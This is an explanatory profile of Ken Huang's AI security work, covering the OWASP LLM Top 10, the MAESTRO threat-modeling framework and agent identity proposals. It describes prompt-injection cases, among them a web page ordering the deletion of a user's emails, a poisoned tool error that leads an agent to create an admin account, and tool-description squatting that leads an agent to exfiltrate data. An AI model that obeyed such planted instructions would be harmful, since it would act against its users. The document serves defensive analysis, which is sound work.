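# Ken Huang on generative AI security and agentic AI threat modeling

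## Career and books, from blockchain to AI security (to 2025)

Ken Huang writes and consults on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). He runs DistributedApps.ai, a training and consulting company, and co-chairs working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body that publishes free guidance on securing cloud services and, more recently, AI. He came to the subject from corporate security and blockchain. Since 2023 he has edited and co-written books on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Since early 2025 he has worked mainly on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, often with memory and little human input. His proposals for agents include MAESTRO, a seven-layer framework for finding what can go wrong in them, and joint projects on naming agents and scoring their weaknesses. Most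 of this work has several authors, and the software engineer Jerry Huang is a frequent co-author.

### From blockchain to generative AI

Much of the published information about Huang's career comes from Huang himself. In his biography in one of his Springer books, he claims more than twenty years of experience in application security, cloud security and identity and access management (controlling who can log in to what) for financial technology firms and government agencies. The biography also lists two posts at the CSA's Greater China Region, vice-president of research and chair of the blockchain security working group. Only The Org's *Ken Huang*, a profile on a company-directory site, gives a date for the research post, January 2018.

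A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator can secretly rewrite it. "Web3" usually means online services built on such ledgers. Huang co-wrote *Blockchain and Web3* (2022). He wrote a second book, *Web3*, for Cambridge University Press with Youwei Yang, Fan Zhang, Xi Chen and Feng Zhu.

His CSA roles in AI are better supported, because the organisation itself confirms them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* page lists him as a co-chair. In November 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) gave him one of its annual volunteer awards and identified him as co-chair of its working groups on AI Organizational Responsibilities and AI Controls. The announcement also described him as heavily involved in a public working group on generative AI at NIST, the US standards agency, though this claim comes from the CSA and Huang, not from NIST.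 The source for his teaching post is likewise a biography of the kind speakers supply. SC Media's *Ken Huang* page describes him as an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco, teaching a graduate course on generative AI for data security.

Huang moved from blockchain to AI security through a business book, *Beyond AI: ChatGPT, Web3, and the Business Landscape of Tomorrow*, which Springer published in December 2023. He was the first of its five editors, and the other four were academics. Its thesis is that chatbots and blockchain services will change business most when companies combine them. Seven of its twelve chapters cover particular fields, including product management, banking, real estate, nutrition science and government. One chapter covers security and privacy, and another covers law and ethics. Huang's own writing in the book includes the opening chapter, *Overview of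 ChatGPT, Web3, and New Business Landscape* (Huang and Xie, 2023).

*Beyond AI* reflects the year it was written. In its summary, the publisher predicts an impact greater than that of earlier industrial revolutions and says the book explains ChatGPT plug-ins, which let the chatbot use outside services. OpenAI retired those plug-ins in 2024. The academic Wael Badawy reviewed the book favourably for Computing Reviews in January 2025. Booksellers quote him calling it impressive and valuable to business leaders, and praising the organisation of the chapters. He praises the book's breadth and clarity, but his praise is not evidence for or against the forecast about combining the two technologies.

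### Language models, agents and prompt injection

Readers of Huang's later work need to know three terms. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions or write code. A language model application is ordinary software built around a language model. It adds standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), often fetches documents relevant to the user's question, sends all of this to the model as one stretch of text, and shows the answer to a person or passes it to another program. In an agent, the model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or running a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

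That one stretch of text makes possible prompt injection, the weakness that gets the most attention in this field. In a prompt injection, text reaches the model as data, but the model follows it as an instruction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023), a volunteer body known for ranked lists of software risks, separated two forms in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In a direct injection, users type the hostile instruction themselves, for instance to make a support chatbot disregard its developer's rules. In an indirect injection, an attacker plants the instruction in a web page or file for someone else's application to read. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to delete the user's emails, and the model, which has access to the mailbox, follows it. The planted text can be invisible to people as long as the software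 can parse it.

OWASP explained that language models do not separate instructions from outside data, and concluded that no foolproof prevention exists inside the model. It therefore advised developers to build protections into the surrounding software by giving the model only the access its task needs, marking outside content as untrusted, and requiring a person's approval before privileged actions such as sending or deleting mail. These measures reduce the damage a model can do if an attacker fools it.

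Analysts use threat modeling to decide which of these precautions a system needs. They work out in advance what could go wrong, how likely and harmful it is, and what to do about it. Microsoft's older scheme, STRIDE, lists six types of threat to look for. One example of a system to model is an agent that reads invoices from a mailbox and can order payments from a bank account.

- Spoofing: a fraudster writes under the name of a real supplier.
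- Tampering: someone changes the account number in the stored supplier record.
- Repudiation: a manager denies having approved a payment, and no log can settle the matter.
- Information disclosure: the agent quotes one supplier's prices in a reply to another.
- Denial of service: thousands of junk invoices use up the agent's computing budget.
- Elevation of privilege: a sender who may only submit invoices gets the agent to issue a payment, perhaps by means of a prompt injection in the invoice.

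The team then ranks the threats and picks countermeasures, for example a telephone call to the supplier whenever bank details change.

Such an analysis also has to cover two newer standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect models to tools and data. A program called a server describes the functions it offers, the model selects one and fills in the details, and the application sends the request. The invoice agent might reach its accounting system this way. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes its address and a description of its skills, so that another agent can delegate a task to it and receive progress reports and results. The invoice agent could use A2A to query a supplier's agent, which a different company built and controls.

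### The OWASP Top 10

Huang contributed to the 2023 OWASP list, though how much is uncertain. His name and company are on the page that credits the core team and contributors, and the CSA calls him a core contributor. In *Book Introduction*, the post that introduced his 2024 book, Huang (2024) thanked the project's leader, Steve Wilson, for engaging him as a core member and co-author. The credits list names and employers but not who wrote each entry, so none of the ten can be attributed to Huang individually.

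The list was a collective effort by nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active, by OWASP's count. They wrote up 43 possible threats and cut these to ten through rounds of voting and review. Prompt injection came first. Other entries covered training data poisoning, disclosure of confidential information, model theft, and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

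The 2023 list was made by vote and reflected what practitioners feared, at a time when there was little other evidence. The September 2026 edition has a firmer basis, because the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection kept first place, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners were more concerned about it than the recorded cases would suggest. The attack may be rarer than experts suppose, or victims may fail to notice it, since OWASP warned in 2023 that a successful injection can leave the user unaware. Excessive agency rose from eighth place in 2023 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. Wilson attributes this to AI moving from generating content to acting on its own, and says designers should now assume a model will sometimes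 be fooled.

### *Generative AI Security* (2024)

Huang began his first book devoted to AI security in January 2023, and Springer published it as *Generative AI Security: Theories and Practices* in April 2024. The book's advice is the work of a team. Huang led a group of six editors that included Yang Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Another nineteen people were co-authors and fourteen wrote forewords or recommendations, for a total of thirty-nine contributors including Huang.

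The book argues that organisations have adopted generative AI for competitive advantage while treating security as an afterthought, and that they underestimate the new opportunities this gives attackers. Huang distinguished the book from speculation about existential risk and aimed it at people with systems to protect today. The first two of its ten chapters explain the technology and its risks. The next five cover regulation, security programmes, data, models and applications, and the last three cover daily operations, including the use of generative AI for defence. The chapter on models describes specific attacks, such as membership inference, in which an outsider probes a model to learn whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It also has a section on protecting models with blockchain, Huang's earlier field.

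The most practical advice is in the fourth chapter, *Build Your Security Program for GenAI* (2024). It calls for a written policy that sets goals, explains how the organisation manages risk, lists the rules it must meet and sets the consequences of a breach. The policy should prioritise model integrity, data privacy, resistance to attack and regulatory compliance. Processes for risk, development and access put the policy into effect, and detailed procedures support those processes. A security manager would recognise this structure from other software. Huang also recommends building security in from the start of a project, which is similarly familiar advice.

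Huang expected the book's principles to hold for at least a decade. Some probably will, since limiting access and checking inputs are much older than language models. Its description of the technology has aged faster. The editors stopped adding material on 28 November 2023, when agents were still a side topic. The book covers them in a short passage in the first chapter and in two of the seven main sections of the chapter on applications. The final chapter is largely a survey of named products, which tends to date faster than the rest of a technical book.

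Huang invited most of the published praise for the book, including that from Jim Reavis, the CSA's chief executive. Two other senior CSA staff were co-authors of the book, and the post introducing it appeared on the CSA's website. The praise is no substitute for an outside review, though none of these ties count against the book's contents.

### What the CSA papers of 2024 ask of an organisation

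Ken Huang was a lead author of three papers in the Cloud Security Alliance's series *AI Organizational Responsibilities*. The first, published in May 2024 with Jerry Huang as the other lead author, covers core security responsibilities, and the Alliance offers it as a blueprint for enterprises. The second, published in October 2024, covers governance, risk management, compliance and culture. The third, published in early 2025, covers the security of language model applications and tools.

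The first paper, *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024), starts by distinguishing the platform that supplies the model, the application built on it, and the people who use the application. Who must secure what depends on how the organisation buys its AI. A company that subscribes to a finished service mainly has to configure it properly and manage its users. If the company rents only computing power and runs its own model, it has to protect everything from the training data upward.

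For each duty the authors then set a measure, name the people in charge and describe how to carry out and monitor the work. Their treatment of data authenticity, the assurance that nobody has falsified the data behind a model, shows the method:

| Element | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of data audited for authenticity, with a target of 100% over a set period |
| Does the work | Data management team |
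| Answers for the result | Chief data officer |
| Gives advice | Legal and compliance departments |
| Stays informed | Security team |
| Method | Regular audits, with checks on where data came from and searches for anomalies |

An organisation could act on this right away, which it could not do with most general principles about AI. The roles are suggestions for companies to adapt.

Huang and Huang set a privacy target of cutting identifiable personal data by 99%. The figure means little until a company decides what counts as identifiable, because age, postcode and gender can together single a person out even after names are removed. Huang and Huang do separate these indirect identifiers from direct ones like card numbers, and allow the indirect ones to be treated more loosely so that the data stay useful. The paper is less reliable on the law. It describes the European Union's General Data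 Protection Regulation as requiring explicit consent before any collection of personal data, but consent is one of six lawful grounds for processing, so a company that followed the paper would ask for consent it did not need.

Huang and Huang call the paper a working draft and base it on expert practice and existing standards. They present no trial showing that the measures reduce breaches. The first reference they list as essential is Ken Huang's own 2024 book, which they slightly mistitle *Generative AI safety*. The book and the paper also share several contributors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

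### *Agentic AI* (2025)

Springer published Huang's *Agentic AI: Theories and Practices* in June 2025, fourteen months after *Generative AI Security*. He was the sole editor this time and an author of all twelve chapters. He wrote three alone, on the history of agents and their use in business workflows and healthcare. He wrote the other nine with various colleagues, most often Jerry Huang.

The publisher's description of *Agentic AI* presents agents as reshaping sectors from finance to healthcare. The book traces their development from early programs to current autonomous systems, sorts them into types, and introduces software for building them, such as AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI. Further chapters cover coordination among agents, an economy in which agents take part, and uses in banking, insurance and robotics.

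Three co-written chapters cover security. Ken Huang, Jerry Huang and the security writer Chris Hughes wrote one on agents in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their weaknesses, and one on agents in defence. Krystal Jackson joined them for the closing chapter, on the safety and security of agents themselves. The division matters because attackers and defenders can both use agents, and agents can also be attacked. A company that uses agents to guard its network therefore gives attackers something new to hijack.

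Huang and Hughes later wrote a separate book on that last problem, *Securing AI Agents*. The technology writer Bob Gourley, whose own work on agents is for executives and board members, recommended it to people who do the hands-on work. In the book, he advised them to read it through once and then keep it as a reference from first design to security testing and operation.

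## The MAESTRO framework and its use on agent protocols (from February 2025)

In February 2025, before *Agentic AI* came out, Huang published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method of threat modeling for AI agents. He and several co-authors have since applied it to the protocols that agents use.

### The case against older methods

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post on the CSA's website, Huang (2025) examined six existing methods and found all of them incomplete for agents. The methods were STRIDE; PASTA, a seven-stage process that takes the attacker's point of view; LINDDUN, which covers privacy; OCTAVE, which covers risk to a whole organisation; Trike, which models who may do what to which assets; and VAST, which fits threat modeling into fast software development. Huang does not dismiss them, and thinks, for example, that STRIDE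 is a good starting point and that LINDDUN is essential where agents handle personal data.

He argues that none of the six deals properly with autonomy, machine learning or interaction between agents. An autonomous agent can act unpredictably or pursue a corrupted goal, such as a trading agent that maximises losses. Attackers can corrupt a machine learning model's training data, craft inputs that fool it, or copy it by querying it. Agents that interact can collude to fix prices, or compete for resources until they cause unintended harm.

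Huang reached this conclusion by comparing what the methods cover, not by applying them to a real agent and counting what they missed. Some of the gaps are narrower than he suggests. An analyst using STRIDE could classify corrupted training data as tampering and a fake agent as spoofing. Huang's case is much stronger for an agent that misunderstands its goal and does damage with no attacker involved, because STRIDE has no obvious category for that.

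### Seven layers

MAESTRO sorts threats by where in an agent system they arise, rather than by what goes wrong, as STRIDE does. Huang divides the system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model or other AI at the core | An attacker copies the model by sending it many queries |
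| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the pipelines that supply the agent | An attacker alters stored records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits from which developers build agents | An attacker plants malicious code in a library the toolkit uses |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and cloud services that run the agent | An intruder uses the machines to mine cryptocurrency |
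| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose confidential data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Security controls, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker disguises an intrusion so that an AI security agent misses it |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The setting where agents meet users, business software and other agents | An attacker poses as a legitimate agent |

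Huang calls layer 6 "vertical" because security controls have to work inside all the other layers. For example, a database and a server each need their own access rules. However, all seven threats he lists for layer 6 concern AI agents that do security work, so the list doesn't cover ordinary security controls.

The seven lists contain fifty threats in total. Prompt injection is not named among them, although it was first on the OWASP list that Huang had contributed to. He mentions it only later in the post, as a danger to chatbots that accept almost any input.

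Threats can also cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in a container, the software package in which an agent runs (layer 4), to gain access to the running agent. The attacker then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). Training on that data during the next update corrupts the model (layer 1). This last step works only if the organisation trains its model on that store. Many companies rent a model and never train it, but false data could still mislead their agent when it looks something up.

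### The six steps

Huang's procedure has six steps. The invoice agent from the earlier STRIDE example shows what each involves.

1. Break the system into parts by layer, and record what the agent can do, what its goals are and whom it deals with. The supplier records belong in layer 2, for instance, and the payment logs in layer 5.
2. Go through the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to the system. In layer 2, someone might change a supplier's account number.
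3. Look for threats that cross layers. A planted instruction in an invoice might mislead the model and end in a real payment.
4. Estimate how likely and how harmful each threat is, and rank them.
5. Plan countermeasures for single layers, for the connections between layers and for the AI itself.
6. Put the countermeasures in place, watch for new threats and update the analysis as the system changes.

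Most of this is ordinary threat modeling. MAESTRO adds to it in the second and third steps, which give the analyst a list of AI threats and a reason to follow an attack from one part of the system to another. The fourth step is the weakest, because Huang tells readers to use a risk matrix without defining the matrix or a scale for it.

### A forged supplier on Agent2Agent

Huang and Idan Habler, a security researcher at the software company Intuit, applied MAESTRO to A2A within weeks of Google's announcement of the protocol, in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (2025). They began by sorting the parts of the protocol into layers. They assigned the messages and files that agents exchange to layer 2, and the server that receives tasks to layer 3, along with the Agent Card, A2A's name for an agent's public description.

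One of Huang and Habler's layer 3 threats is a server that impersonates a trusted company's. Suppose the invoice agent wants to ask a supplier's agent about a bill. An attacker publishes an Agent Card with the supplier's name and logo and a web address that resembles the real one. The attacker then lures the invoice agent to the false server, perhaps by corrupting the lookup that turns a web address into a machine's location. If the invoice agent trusts the card, it may hand over confidential data or accept hostile instructions. Huang and Habler consider this moderately likely and potentially very harmful, and rate the risk as high.

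They propose ten countermeasures. A cryptographic signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates before they exchange anything. The agent can look up which server belongs to which company in a trusted registry, and DNSSEC protects the address lookup from forgery. Other measures limit or record damage, such as extra authentication before sensitive operations and detailed logs of every exchange.

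A company that used only one of these measures could still fall for the fraud. An attacker can sign a forged card with their own key, and the signature will pass the check, so the invoice agent also needs a registry or other authority that identifies the supplier's key. If the attacker takes over one of the supplier's real servers, the certificates may also be valid, and the company then depends on monitoring to detect odd behaviour.

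### Unsafe tools on the Model Context Protocol

Huang's main analysis of MCP includes code, which makes it more concrete. Huang and Chen (2025), in *A Primer on Model Context Protocol (MCP) Secure Implementation*, presented a sample assistant for the operators of an electricity grid and then went through the seven layers looking for ways to attack an MCP system. They concluded that prompt injection is the main way to start an attack. How much damage follows depends largely on the tools the model can reach, as they showed with four deliberately unsafe ones:

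- A tool that pastes text from the model straight into a database command, so hostile text can change what the command does (layer 2).
- A tool that runs any database command at all (layer 7).
- A tool that reveals the server's settings, which often include passwords and keys (layer 4).
- A tool that returns every record without checking who is asking (layers 2 and 6).

Huang and Chen put the server first because it runs the tools. They advise developers to give each tool one narrow function, check everything the model sends, and verify the user's permissions. The host, the program around the model, should allow only approved tools and ask the user to confirm before it deletes data or moves money. The client, which connects the host to the server, should log each request and result.

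This is sound advice, and most of it would apply to any web application. The difference is that an attacker can now reach an old flaw by persuading a model to use it. The flaws were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such flaws are in real MCP servers.

The article also needed more checking. A stray paragraph just before the security analysis begins "Of course. I have analyzed the initial guide" and promises to add a section on security. It looks like a chatbot's reply, so a language model probably drafted some of what follows. In the sample code, the client calls a function that the host never defines, and the assistant would fail the first time it used a tool.

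Three months later, Huang alone wrote *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Huang, 2025), which would be more useful to someone who runs an MCP server. It starts from ten cases of abuse instead of the seven layers. In one, a server uses the same powerful credential for all its users, so one customer can read another's records. In another, an attacker triggers thousands of costly database queries and runs up the victim's cloud bill. Huang's countermeasures are specific enough to test: a separate sealed environment for every tool call, credentials that expire after five minutes, and a limit of 100 requests a minute for each user.

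### Automating the analysis with TITO

Threat models go out of date quickly because developers keep giving agents new tools. Steven Leath, an application security engineer, tried to solve this by building MAESTRO's layers into TITO, a free program that scans an agent's source code. Leath and Huang (2026) explained in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that TITO looks for calls to language models, lists of tools, memory and links between agents. It assigns them to layers and traces how data moves among them. A team can run it on every proposed code change, see only the threats the change adds, and block the change if one is serious.

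Leath and Huang tried TITO on a sample agent that could run system commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, such as databases and secret keys, with 169 data flows between them, and 9 threats. The most useful finding was that user text reached the model unchecked and the model's output went unchecked to the tools, so a successful prompt injection would have given the attacker the equivalent of a command line on the server. The agent also saved its conversations, so a planted instruction could have affected later sessions.

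The threat that TITO rated critical is less convincing. TITO flagged an OpenAI key passing from the agent's settings into a request to an outside address. Every customer sends a key this way to use OpenAI's service, so this was a false alarm unless the address belonged to someone other than OpenAI. Leath and Huang do not say that it did.

Leath and Huang give no error rate and do not compare TITO with another scanner or a human analyst. They report that every agent with tools has critical findings, and they attribute this to how people build agents. They may be right, but a scanner that raised too many alarms would give the same result.

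TITO covers only layers 1 to 3, because source code contains little information about servers, monitoring, compliance or the other agents a system will interact with. But Leath and Huang describe the sample agent's chain as running from layer 1 through layer 3 to layer 4, where they place tool actions.

### One threat, several layers

In the original framework, layer 4 is deployment and infrastructure, and tool misuse belongs to layer 7, where Huang and Chen kept it in 2025. The placement of credential threats has also changed. Huang first put attacks on an agent's identity in layer 7, and two months later he and Habler put the theft of an agent's keys in layer 6.

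Other MAESTRO users have the same trouble assigning threats to layers. In Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, Shad Malloy, a consultant at the security company, analyses an agent that books flights. He puts the agent's excessive permissions in layer 6 at one point and layer 4 at another. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses an agent payment protocol, has its own rule for threats that change a tool's description, placing them in layer 7, 3 or 2 depending on what the attacker changes.

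A single team loses little by assigning a threat to the wrong layer, provided it still deals with the threat. The inconsistency matters more when people compare analyses or automate them. For example, whether TITO, a scanner limited to layers 1 to 3, should catch tool misuse depends on whose version of the layers one follows. If even Huang's own articles disagree, MAESTRO is useful for thinking about a system but not yet reliable for classifying findings. A written rule for borderline cases would help.

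### Experiments by other researchers

Two university groups have used MAESTRO on working systems. Ken Huang is not an author of either study, though Habler co-wrote the second.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) identified ten threats to a network-monitoring agent they had built at Texas Tech University, and tested two of them. First they flooded the agent with recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second, and the gap between its status updates grew from 7–8 seconds to more than 13. Then they added 20 false reports of serious attacks to its memory file. The agent treated the reports as real and recorded network traffic for longer than necessary, which produced huge files and slowed its analysis.

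Both attacks worked, but this is little evidence that MAESTRO is better than the older methods. Denial of service and tampering are two of STRIDE's six categories, so an analyst using STRIDE could have found both. Zambare and colleagues also applied the layers inconsistently, listing four of the ten threats under one main layer in one table and a different one in another.

They supplied the scale that Huang left out. They score likelihood, impact and ease of attack from 1 to 3 and multiply the three numbers. Flooding scored 27, the maximum. Planting false entries in the agent's stored knowledge scored only 9 because they rated it hard to carry out. After the experiment, they described the same attack as taking little effort, so the scores depend heavily on the first guess.

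The second study, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways for agents to use MCP. In the usual design, the model calls one tool at a time and reads each result. In the newer one, the model writes a program that calls all the tools it needs, and reads only the final result. On tasks across ten servers, the newer design used less text and took less time. Quality was about the same in most cases, but lower on some tasks that involved three servers.

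The newer design also gives attackers more opportunities. Felendler and colleagues identified sixteen types of attack, assigned each to a layer and tested four. All four worked on the newer design, but only two worked on the older one. In one attack that worked only on the newer design, a hostile tool returned an error message containing an instruction. The agent read the message while repairing its program, and the repaired program created an administrator account for the attacker. The agent never left its sealed environment, so isolation alone would not have stopped the attack.

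The study's defences blocked all four attacks, but nobody deliberately tried to bypass them. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. The study also covers less of MAESTRO than it seems to. Its summary marks every layer except layer 4 as tested, but the study assigns its four attacks to layers 1, 2, 3 and 7.

### Complexity, overlap and ranking

Soon after MAESTRO appeared, threat modeling specialists Tarandach, Coles and Romeo compared it with STRIDE and PASTA in *Decoding Mastro*, an episode of their podcast, and discussed whether it might be too complex for developers. The worry is reasonable because a developer can learn STRIDE's six categories in an afternoon, whereas MAESTRO has seven layers, fifty threats and further threats that cross the layers, and some of its terms require knowledge of machine learning.

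Malloy objects that MAESTRO overlaps with STRIDE. He argues that STRIDE is enough for an agent that only looks things up in a company database, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would barely change the threats. He finds MAESTRO more useful once the agent deals with outside airlines and the company's approval system, because an airline's reply might contain a hidden instruction to skip the approval. Even then he would use both methods, since STRIDE makes the analyst consider who might attack and where data passes between parties that do not fully trust each other.

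Some researchers still don't use MAESTRO. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed MCP with STRIDE and with DREAD, an older scheme for scoring threats. The lead author is Charoes Huang of the New York Institute of Technology, not Ken Huang.

In response to the objection that MAESTRO overlaps with STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN, Ken Huang says it extends them and was never meant to replace them. This is consistent with the original post and largely answers the objection. But it makes the complexity worse, because a team that follows the advice has to learn an older method as well as MAESTRO.

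The difficulty of ranking threats is more serious, and Huang's own collaborations provide the clearest evidence of it. He and Habler listed fourteen threats to A2A within single layers and rated nine of them as high risk, so a team with a small budget has little idea where to begin. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. Leath and Huang acknowledge the problem, and their tool prioritizes the measures that address the most threats. That is a sensible way to save work, but a measure that stops one disastrous attack may deserve priority over one that stops ten minor ones.

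Others have adopted the framework nonetheless. Esperón (2025), in *MAESTRO*, announced its inclusion in IriusRisk, a commercial threat-modeling tool. In April 2025 OWASP issued its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies OWASP's own list of agent threats to systems of several agents and organises the analysis by MAESTRO's layers. Huang has also moved from analysis to design with ORCHIDEAS, an approach he introduced in 2026.

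*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) found gaps in the OWASP guide's coverage of agents that coordinate in secret, agents that pass on more authority than they should, and reasoning errors that spread from a planning agent to the agents that carry out its plan. These threats arise from interaction between agents, and Huang had criticized the older methods for missing threats of this kind.

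## Identity and naming for AI agents (from March 2025)

The forged supplier on A2A succeeds because the invoice agent has no reliable way to check whose agent it is dealing with. Huang began publishing about this problem in March 2025, shortly before the A2A analysis. He and his co-authors have since proposed a new kind of identity for agents and a directory where agents can look each other up.

### Why ordinary logins fit agents badly

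Many companies control access with standards such as OAuth and SAML. OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, such as letting a calendar app read their email. SAML lets an employee use one company login for many services. In *Agentic AI Identity Management Approach*, published on the CSA's website, Huang (2025) argued that both standards suit people and fixed services better than agents.

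Huang's main complaint is that the permissions are too broad and last too long. An agent's needs can change from one step to the next, but an OAuth permission usually stays the same until it expires. Under both standards, whoever has logged in also tends to stay trusted for the rest of the session, even if an attacker takes over the agent halfway through. Huang would rather give an agent a credential for one task. An agent analysing medical records would get access only to the records of the patients it was working on, and would lose it when the analysis was finished.

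Delegation is harder. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a user, Alice, who gives a financial task to a planning agent. The planner starts a second agent for market research and a third for tax. If the tax agent opens client files it has no right to see, OAuth gives no clear record of how much of Alice's authority the planner passed on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025), an August report that repeats much of this paper, adds that traditional OAuth permissions cannot express something as specific as "all photos from last week".

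These gaps are real, but OAuth is more flexible than this suggests. One extension already lets an application request detailed permissions, and another lets a service act for someone else and record who that is. Huang himself notes that Amazon and Google issue temporary credentials. The August report argues that adapting existing protocols is not enough, and then lists the changes OAuth needs.

### One request, fifteen minutes

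The design in the May 2025 paper relies on digital signatures. Each agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The agent signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm where the message came from and that nobody has altered it.

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a lasting name that leads to an agent's public key. The agent's owner can create one without relying on a single central provider. A verifiable credential is a statement about the agent signed by someone else, such as a personnel department's confirmation that it may do a financial analyst's work. Huang and his co-authors also want the identity to record the agent's owner, software version, purpose and permitted tools. If an agent is copied or starts another agent, the new agent gets its own identity.

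One of their examples follows a temporary agent that needs a tool:

1. A workflow program starts the agent to transform some data. The agent has its own DID.
2. The program searches a directory for a suitable tool and receives the tool's DID.
3. The program gives the agent a credential that is valid from 14:30 to 14:45. It covers one tool, one action and one job, and specifies where the agent may read and write data.
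4. The agent calls the tool over MCP and attaches its DID and the credential.
5. Software in front of the tool checks both, and a policy engine decides whether to allow the call.
6. At 14:45 the credential expires.

A stolen credential works for only fifteen minutes and one job, so it is much less dangerous than a stolen permanent password to the whole tool. But the sample call contains no signature made with the agent's private key, so a thief can use the credential without that key unless the tool separately requires a signature. The August report criticises OAuth tokens for the same weakness.

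Another example has a similar gap. A financial agent must show credentials for its role, its skills and its compliance with accounting law before it can read a sales table. The sample policy checks the type of each credential but not its issuer, so an earlier check would have to reject any that the agent's owner had made up.

To revoke access, a company can cancel one credential, cancel the agent's whole DID, or end all its sessions at once. To end all the sessions, a central service marks the agent as terminated, and small plugins on each communication protocol block its requests. This would address the problem that cancelling an OAuth token doesn't guarantee that every service ends its session. However, it works only where someone has installed the plugins. Even if the DIDs are decentralized, it also relies on a central service, which would be an obvious target.

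Huang and colleagues link to demonstration code for the identities but report no measurements. They suggest tracking revocation time and authorisation delay, and leave benchmarking to future work.

### A registry against tool squatting

The temporary agent also has to find the right tool. In *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (April 2025), Narajala, Huang and Habler examined what happens when it finds the wrong one. They define tool squatting as deceptively registering or describing a tool to mislead agents.

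In their first example, an insider edits the description of a company's sales-data tool. The new text claims that the tool also sends a copy of the data to an outside backup service, which the attacker controls. An agent reads this, treats the backup as a normal feature and sends the data there itself. In the second, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner with access to all the company's code, and the scanner quietly inserts back doors.

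The proposed defence uses two registries, one for tools and one for agents, and only administrators can add entries. After logging in, an agent sees only the tools it may use and receives a short-lived credential for each approved request. Each tool also has a trust score, based partly on how current its software is and whether its components have known flaws. A company can refuse any tool below a chosen score.

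The registry would help with the altered description if agents use the registry's version and ignore the server's. It would help much less with the rogue administrator, because Narajala and colleagues assume that the administrator is trustworthy. They suggest having two people review each registration, and a company worried about insiders should insist on it. The trust score would not catch the fake scanner, because a new malicious program can have up-to-date components and no known flaws.

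Narajala and colleagues only outline a possible prototype. They have not yet defined the formula for the score or simulated an attack.

### Domain names and certificates

A company's administrators can approve its own tools but not every agent on the internet, so Huang turned to the system that already identifies websites.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Someone who registers a domain controls its DNS records and can point the name at any machine. DNS alone does not show who that person is.

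A certificate is a file that links a public key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and other software trust in advance, signs the file. Before signing the most common type, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. For organisation validation and extended validation, it also checks the company behind the application. All three types allow an encrypted connection, so a padlock in a browser does not show that a business is genuine.

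### The first Agent Name Service

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed a directory that would work for A2A, MCP and other protocols. Each agent gets a six-part name that gives its protocol, agent name, capability, provider, version and an optional extra label. Their example is `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`, which has only two numbers in the version, although their rules require three.

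To register, an agent sends its details and a request for a certificate. A registration authority checks the identity of the agent and its owner, a certificate authority issues the certificate, and the registry stores the details and the certificate.

Another agent can then look up the name. The service finds matching entries and picks the newest version that meets the request. It checks the registry's signature on the entry, follows the agent's certificate back to a trusted authority and makes sure nobody has revoked it. If everything passes, the service returns the address and the two agents communicate directly. By default, the requesting agent can reuse the answer for five minutes before checking again.

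The weak point is the provider's name, because "AcmeCorp" reliably identifies the company only if the registry stops others from using it. Huang and colleagues recognise this and suggest a governing body like ICANN, which oversees internet domain names. They analysed threats to the design with MAESTRO and linked to prototype code, but left speed tests and evaluation of the prototype to later work.

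GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, released an early version of its own ANS service in November 2025. Huang writes in *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks* that GoDaddy kept the six-part names and added customer identity checks and a public record of registrations.

### Version 2

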